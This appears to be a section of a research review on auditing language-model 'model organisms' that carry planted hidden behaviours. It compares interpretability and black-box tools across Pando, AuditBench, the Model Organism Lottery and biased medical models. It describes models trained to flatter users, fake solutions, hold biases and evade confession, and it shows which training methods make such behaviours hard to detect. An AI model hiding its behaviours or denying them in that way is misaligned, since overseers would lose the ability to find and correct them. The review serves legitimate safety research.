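The agents also could not choose their own inputs. The researchers define the relevant fields by changing one field at a time and checking whether the output changes. An auditor who could run the model on any input could do the same without looking inside it. When Claude proposed altering inputs during the automated search, the researchers told it this was against the rules. The advantage of relevance patching over black-box methods therefore applies to auditors who have only a small, fixed set of examples.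 Zhong and colleagues suggest letting agents choose their inputs as the next step.

Another objection is that the test was unfair to some of the tools. The sparse autoencoders and the circuit tracer's components were trained on the original Gemma-2-2B, and nobody adjusted them or the logit lens to the fine-tuned copies, which may have developed patterns that these tools cannot represent well. *How to train your model organism* found that the logit lens improved most on the Pando models whose general abilities recovered most under retraining, which gives some support to this concern.

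Zhong and colleagues tried to keep some models closer to the original by mixing general text into their training. They tested this on car rules of depth 1 to 3, with 60 models for each kind of text, and concluded that it did not significantly help the white-box methods. But with web text, the logit lens scored 82.8 per cent and the examples alone scored 78.4, a bigger lead than the plain gradient had in the main test. With instruction-following data, the logit lens scored 81.9 and the examples alone scored 83.0, so its lead with web text may have been chance. Relevance patching was still the best method with both kinds of text.

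#### Why the failures may matter more than the successes

Zhong and colleagues argue that success in such a simple setting would not guarantee success in real audits, but that failure is a bad sign. The agents had ten clearly labelled fields and rules that used at most four of them, and most of the tools still added nothing. Tools that do not help here seem unlikely to help with subtler behaviour in larger models.

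This argument has the same weakness as the similar one for InterpBench, because a simple task is not necessarily easier for every tool. Sparse autoencoders may be better at revealing a concept nobody thought to look for than at ranking ten fields the auditor already knows about. Pando is good evidence against using the untuned versions to recover rules like these, but much weaker against using them to explore a model.

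Later work suggests that the problem goes beyond planted rules. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into the models. In one case, Gemma-3-27B tried 30 times to describe what a short program does and misdescribed it 26 times. When the researchers changed two misleading names in the program from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts.

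Claude Opus 4.8 then had to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or sparse autoencoders than with the transcript alone. The result was the same with other predictor models.

All three kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests on fine-tuned models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour often produces a concept in the activations that is absent from the prompt, which makes it easy to notice. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, and the tools rarely show how it is connected to the model's behaviour. The researchers did not test gradient methods, so it is unclear whether relevance patching would help with natural behaviours.

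## How the way a behaviour is planted changes the scores

Zhong and colleagues planted every rule in Pando by training on example answers. A tool that finds a behaviour planted this way may be good at finding what models rely on, or the training may have left something unusually easy to find. To tell which, researchers have planted the same behaviour in several ways and compared the scores.

### Ways to plant a behaviour

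Researchers make most model organisms by training an ordinary chat model further on a narrow set of data (fine-tuning). The simplest data are demonstrations, conversations where the assistant shows the behaviour. To plant a preference for Italian food, researchers might use conversations where the user asks for dinner ideas and the assistant suggests risotto.

Synthetic documents describe a behaviour or assert a false belief without demonstrating it. A model trained on thousands of invented articles about professional bakers who set their ovens to 450°F will start to recommend that temperature.

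Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. If one answer recommends Italian food and the other doesn't, the training makes the first more likely relative to the second.

Researchers can mix unrelated text into any of these datasets. They can also plant the behaviour during ordinary training by altering a small part of the data that turns the model into an assistant. Another method is distillation, in which a model that already has the behaviour answers a set of prompts and a model without it trains on those answers.

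### A trace that gives the topic away

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms. They ran each one and its original version on the same 10,000 passages of random text, and subtracted:

difference = activation in the fine-tuned model − activation in the original model

They averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens, then used Patchscopes to turn the averages into words. The passages were random and few had anything to do with the planted behaviour, yet between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 tokens were related to the fine-tuning data. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, the top tokens included "Culinary".

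The researchers also added the difference to the model's activations while it wrote, a technique called steering. When they asked the cake model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about a method for baking cakes.

An agent built on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. Given the words, the steered answers and five prompts of its own, it identified the general aim for 91 per cent of the models. When it had 50 prompts but no words or steered answers, the figure was 39 per cent.

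Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by giving cake-related words a higher probability whatever the context. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations along the average difference with its value in the original model. All three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. The result for the third was unclear because almost any replacement disrupted it.

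An interpretability tool can use the trace to name the right topic without identifying when the model gives bad baking advice or how it chooses that advice. This would still help someone who wanted to know what a model had recently been fine-tuned on. But naming the topic is weak evidence that the tool would find a behaviour acquired in ordinary training, especially since Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training.

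Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakened the trace. When half of the data was unrelated, no agent averaged more than 2 out of 5 for its description of the fine-tuning. However, some models also learned the false facts less well, which may explain part of the drop.

### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

*AuditBench* deliberately varies the training. It gives Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers planted each behaviour with demonstrations in some models and with documents in others. They then trained the models not to confess, using either evasive answers alone or evasive answers together with confessions marked as bad. These combinations make 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

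An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each tool. It succeeded if any of its ten guesses named the behaviour. Its success rate, averaged over all the tools, was 51.3 per cent on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and evasive answers alone. It fell to 22.2 per cent on the hardest group, the models trained on demonstrations and marked confessions.

How much the white-box tools helped depended on the group of models. In the easiest group, they raised the agent's success rate from 40.2 per cent with chat alone to an average of 46.9 per cent. They made almost no difference on models trained only on demonstrations and evasive answers. On models trained with marked confessions, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 points when the behaviour was planted with documents and by 3.8 points when it was planted with demonstrations.

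The planting method can also help black-box tools. The best tool overall used a second model to write the openings of raw text passages, which the tested model then continued. It succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on the easiest group, probably because those models had learned their behaviour from raw text. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

Some of these differences may arise simply because the behaviour is stronger in some groups than in others. The researchers confirmed that every model showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did, but they did not make the behaviour equally strong in all four groups.

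### One behaviour, seven training methods

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) controlled for strength. They trained 61 small models, based on OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, to each have one of three harmless behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions.

Six of the seven training methods fine-tune a finished model on demonstrations, documents or preference pairs, with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, repeats the preference stage of OLMo's original training, but with the behaviour written into less than 2.5 per cent of about 378,000 pairs. Integrated training is meant to be closer to how a model might pick up a behaviour by accident.

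The researchers also made 96 distilled models. Each learned from a teacher built on the other base model, because a student that shares its teacher's base can pick up the teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits.

#### Matching the strength of the behaviour

The researchers measured the strength of each behaviour by having a language model judge the answers to 435 prompts on the relevant subject. They adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training until the seven versions of each behaviour were similarly strong. In the OLMo versions, submarines came up in 75 to 81 per cent of answers, false cake facts in 23 to 31 per cent and a preference for Italian food in 9 to 15 per cent.

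The researchers also checked whether the behaviour leaked into answers to unrelated prompts. On 1,000 such prompts, the trained models in the main results showed the behaviour at most 1 per cent of the time. A language model that had not been told the behaviour then tried to guess it from the trained models' ordinary answers to 20 unrelated prompts. It nearly always failed, except with the OLMo models trained on documents about submarines. The researchers left those models out of the main results, along with the matching Gemma models and all their students.

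#### How far the scores spread

Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1 per cent of the time in the trained models and 16.3 per cent of the time in the students of trained teachers. Students averaged 28.9 per cent if their teachers had learned from demonstrations and 5.6 per cent if their teachers had learned from preference pairs. Models with integrated training averaged 10.8 per cent. The same oracles could therefore look fairly good or nearly useless, depending on which of these models a benchmark included.

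For steering, a language model guessed the behaviour from steered and unsteered text, and a judge scored the guess from 1 to 5. These scores also varied widely. Integrated training produced the lowest or second-lowest scores for both steering and oracles in nearly every comparison.

For the logit lens, Szablewski and colleagues took the 100 most likely tokens and added up the probabilities of those related to the behaviour. The table gives this total for OLMo's last layer, with the lens applied to the difference between the trained model and an earlier version without the behaviour. The Jacobian lens gives the same figures at this layer by construction.

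| Training method | Cake facts | Italian food | Submarines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated | 0% | 0.01% | 3.4% |
| Preference pairs, mixed | 0.01% | 0.98% | 9.5% |
| Preference pairs, unmixed | 0% | 0.01% | 20.8% |
| Demonstrations, mixed | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 16.2% |
| Demonstrations, unmixed | 0.04% | 0.02% | 68.7% |
| Documents, mixed | 2.1% | 0.01% | excluded |
| Documents, unmixed | 2.4% | 0.02% | excluded |

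The submarine scores differ by a factor of about 20. The behaviour's strength can't explain this, because the model with the highest score mentioned submarines slightly less often than the model with the lowest. The best training method for the lens is also different for each behaviour, although many of the small values for cakes and Italian food are probably noise.

The high scores also depend on having an earlier version of the model to compare with, which auditors often lack. When the researchers applied the logit lens to the top submarine model's activations without this comparison, the score fell from 68.7 per cent to about 0.001 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did poorly even with the comparison. On unrelated prompts, only one of 12 Gemma models scored above the level expected from noise, and only slightly.

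Chance in training does not seem to explain the spread in scores. The researchers retrained the cake models twice with the data in a different order, and most scores barely moved. Changing the source of the submarine examples had a larger effect, and models trained on newly generated examples were harder to interpret. Switching from OLMo to Gemma sometimes changed which training method gave the highest scores.

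Mixing in unrelated data had a less consistent effect than Minder and colleagues had found. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it lowered accuracy substantially twice, raised it substantially twice and made little difference four times.

#### Whether harder models are more realistic

Szablewski and colleagues recommend including distilled models in benchmarks as hard cases that take few resources to make. They suggest that fine-tuning data often have an unnatural style that makes the planted behaviour easier to find, and that distilled models avoid this because they learn only from their teacher's ordinary answers.

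This is plausible, but a low score does not show that a model is realistic. Distillation also does not always make a behaviour hard to find. Oracles did well on many students whose teachers were instructed in the prompt to show the behaviour, though some of those students also leaked it more. All the models have only about a billion parameters, so larger ones may show a different pattern.

### Damage to the rest of the model

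Two models can show a behaviour equally often while one of them has lost much of its general ability. *How to train your model organism* proposes three criteria for a good model organism:

- It shows the behaviour when it should and not otherwise.
- It keeps the original model's knowledge and chat ability.
- Its written reasoning and activations look natural.

To score the reasoning, a language model studies examples from the original and the fine-tuned model, then guesses which of them wrote a new solution to a school maths problem:

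naturalness of reasoning = 2 × (1 − share of correct guesses)

The score is 1 if the judge is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, and 0.5 if it is right 75 per cent of the time. The score for activations is the share of tokens decoded using Minder and colleagues' method that are unrelated to the planted behaviour.

The researchers applied these tests to the 80 Pando car models trained without explanations. Chat quality averaged 85.7 per cent of the original model's, and naturalness of reasoning only 46.7 per cent. Only about 1.4 per cent of the tokens decoded from the activations were related to the task. Pando's results therefore probably depend little on the kind of trace Minder and colleagues found, but its models are poor stand-ins for a normal chat model.

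#### Retraining the Pando models

The researchers then planted the same 80 rules in fresh copies of Gemma by preference training, and required each copy to follow its rule at least 95 per cent of the time. Chat quality improved, most for the deepest rules, where it rose from 79.6 to 92.2 per cent of the original model's. The judge could identify the fine-tuned model's reasoning 53 to 58 per cent of the time, down from about 77 per cent.

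They also reran nine of Pando's methods on both sets of models. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Changes in the validation scores explained 25 per cent of the variation in the lens's change in accuracy, beyond what rule depth explained. Circuit tracing showed a weaker link, which could disappear when the researchers left out a single model, and no other method showed a reliable link.

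Among the released models, most methods did better on models with more general ability, seemingly because simpler rules are easier to work out and also do less damage when planted. The agent that saw only ten of the model's decisions also did better on these models, though their general ability could not have affected its result, because all ten decisions followed the rule. Once the researchers controlled for how well a single field could reproduce each rule, the correlations largely disappeared. The retraining comparison avoids this confound because it compares each rule with itself.

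#### What the link with ability may mean

The same researchers tested 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models. When they used the logit lens without comparing each model to an earlier version, it revealed more in models that scored higher on knowledge (a correlation of 0.76), chat quality (0.61) and naturalness of reasoning (0.58), although one might have expected damaged models to be easier to read.

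However, most of this pattern reflects the training method. Preference training produced both more capable models and higher logit lens scores, so it is unclear from the data whether ability itself affects the scores. The correlations did not hold for activation oracles, or for the logit lens applied to differences. The readings were also tiny, with none reaching 0.1 per cent in Szablewski and colleagues' own measurements without a comparison model.

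### Medical models with planted biases

*How to train your model organism* also introduces more realistic models, each made by planting one of three biases in Llama 3.1 8B. Depending on the bias, a model tends to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis if the patient is a woman, choose aggressive treatment if the patient is young, or choose low doses if the patient is Asian. The training data included matching cases without the relevant characteristic, so the models learned to apply the bias only when the characteristic was present. The researchers trained the models only on which answer to choose, to keep the models' written reasoning close to that of the original model.

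Preference training did less damage than training on target answers, especially to medical accuracy. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones reduced the damage further:

new weight = (1 − q) × original weight + q × trained weight

If a weight is 1.0 in the original model and 1.5 in the trained model, a q of 0.8 gives a weight of 1.4. In one model biased by age, a q of 0.8 left the bias about as strong as before, but a q of 0.6 or less weakened the bias too much to be useful.

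Mixing in chat data made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons, because the models copied the style of the added data. With one dataset, 11.1 per cent of the models' written solutions used bullet-point lists, compared with 1.5 per cent for the original model. The researchers therefore advise against mixing in chat data without a specific reason. This advice seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues, but these medical models had almost no trace in their activations to remove, and Minder and colleagues had tested a different remedy, adding ordinary web text to synthetic documents. Both sets of results support checking each model instead of using the same method for all of them.

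#### Auditing the biases

A language model then audited the 163 models that had learned their bias well enough. It could question each model and read its reasoning, and in some runs also use a white-box tool. A judge scored the auditor's conclusions from 1 to 5.

The race bias was the easiest to find and the age bias the hardest. This order matched how often the models revealed each bias in their reasoning when they chose the biased answer, which was 79 per cent of the time for race, 44 per cent for sex and 9 per cent for age. All three white-box tools helped with the race bias, but steering the model towards honesty lowered the average score for the age bias by 0.21. In one such audit, the steered model invented a prescription for lithium, which led the auditor to look for a bias involving bipolar disorder.

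The validation scores again correlated with what the tools revealed, but the direction depended on the bias. The Jacobian lens revealed more in race-biased models with higher medical accuracy (correlation 0.49) and less in sex-biased models with better chat quality (−0.40). The researchers conclude that validation scores predict how visible a bias will be. Because the direction varies, though, nobody could use the scores to correct a tool's result on a new behaviour. The researchers also acknowledge that they have not shown any of these links to be causal.

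### Whether varied models can still rank the methods

Minder and colleagues are still optimistic about better-designed model organisms, and *AuditBench* and Szablewski and colleagues both recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways. This is sound advice, because a method that leads across several kinds of training is unlikely to owe its lead to a side effect of one of them.

An average over varied models can still mislead, because the ranking of methods can depend on which models the designers chose. Suppose method A finds 80 per cent of behaviours planted by documents and 20 per cent of those planted by preference training, while method B finds 45 per cent of both. If three-quarters of the models learned from documents, A averages 65 per cent and beats B, but if three-quarters learned from preference training, A averages 35 per cent and loses. A benchmark should therefore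 report a separate score for each kind of training.

Separate scores for each kind of training would settle the ranking only if one method scored highest on all of them. Otherwise, choosing between methods A and B requires knowing which kind of training most resembles the way real models acquire hidden behaviours, and AuditBench says that nobody knows this for future models.

Validation removes obviously broken models, but its criteria are only proxies for realism. A designer could optimise a model to chat well and reason naturally, and still plant the behaviour in a form that ordinary training would never produce. Rankings of interpretability methods based on planted behaviours therefore also need to be checked against behaviours that nobody planted, such as Gemma's mistakes about the program with misleading names.
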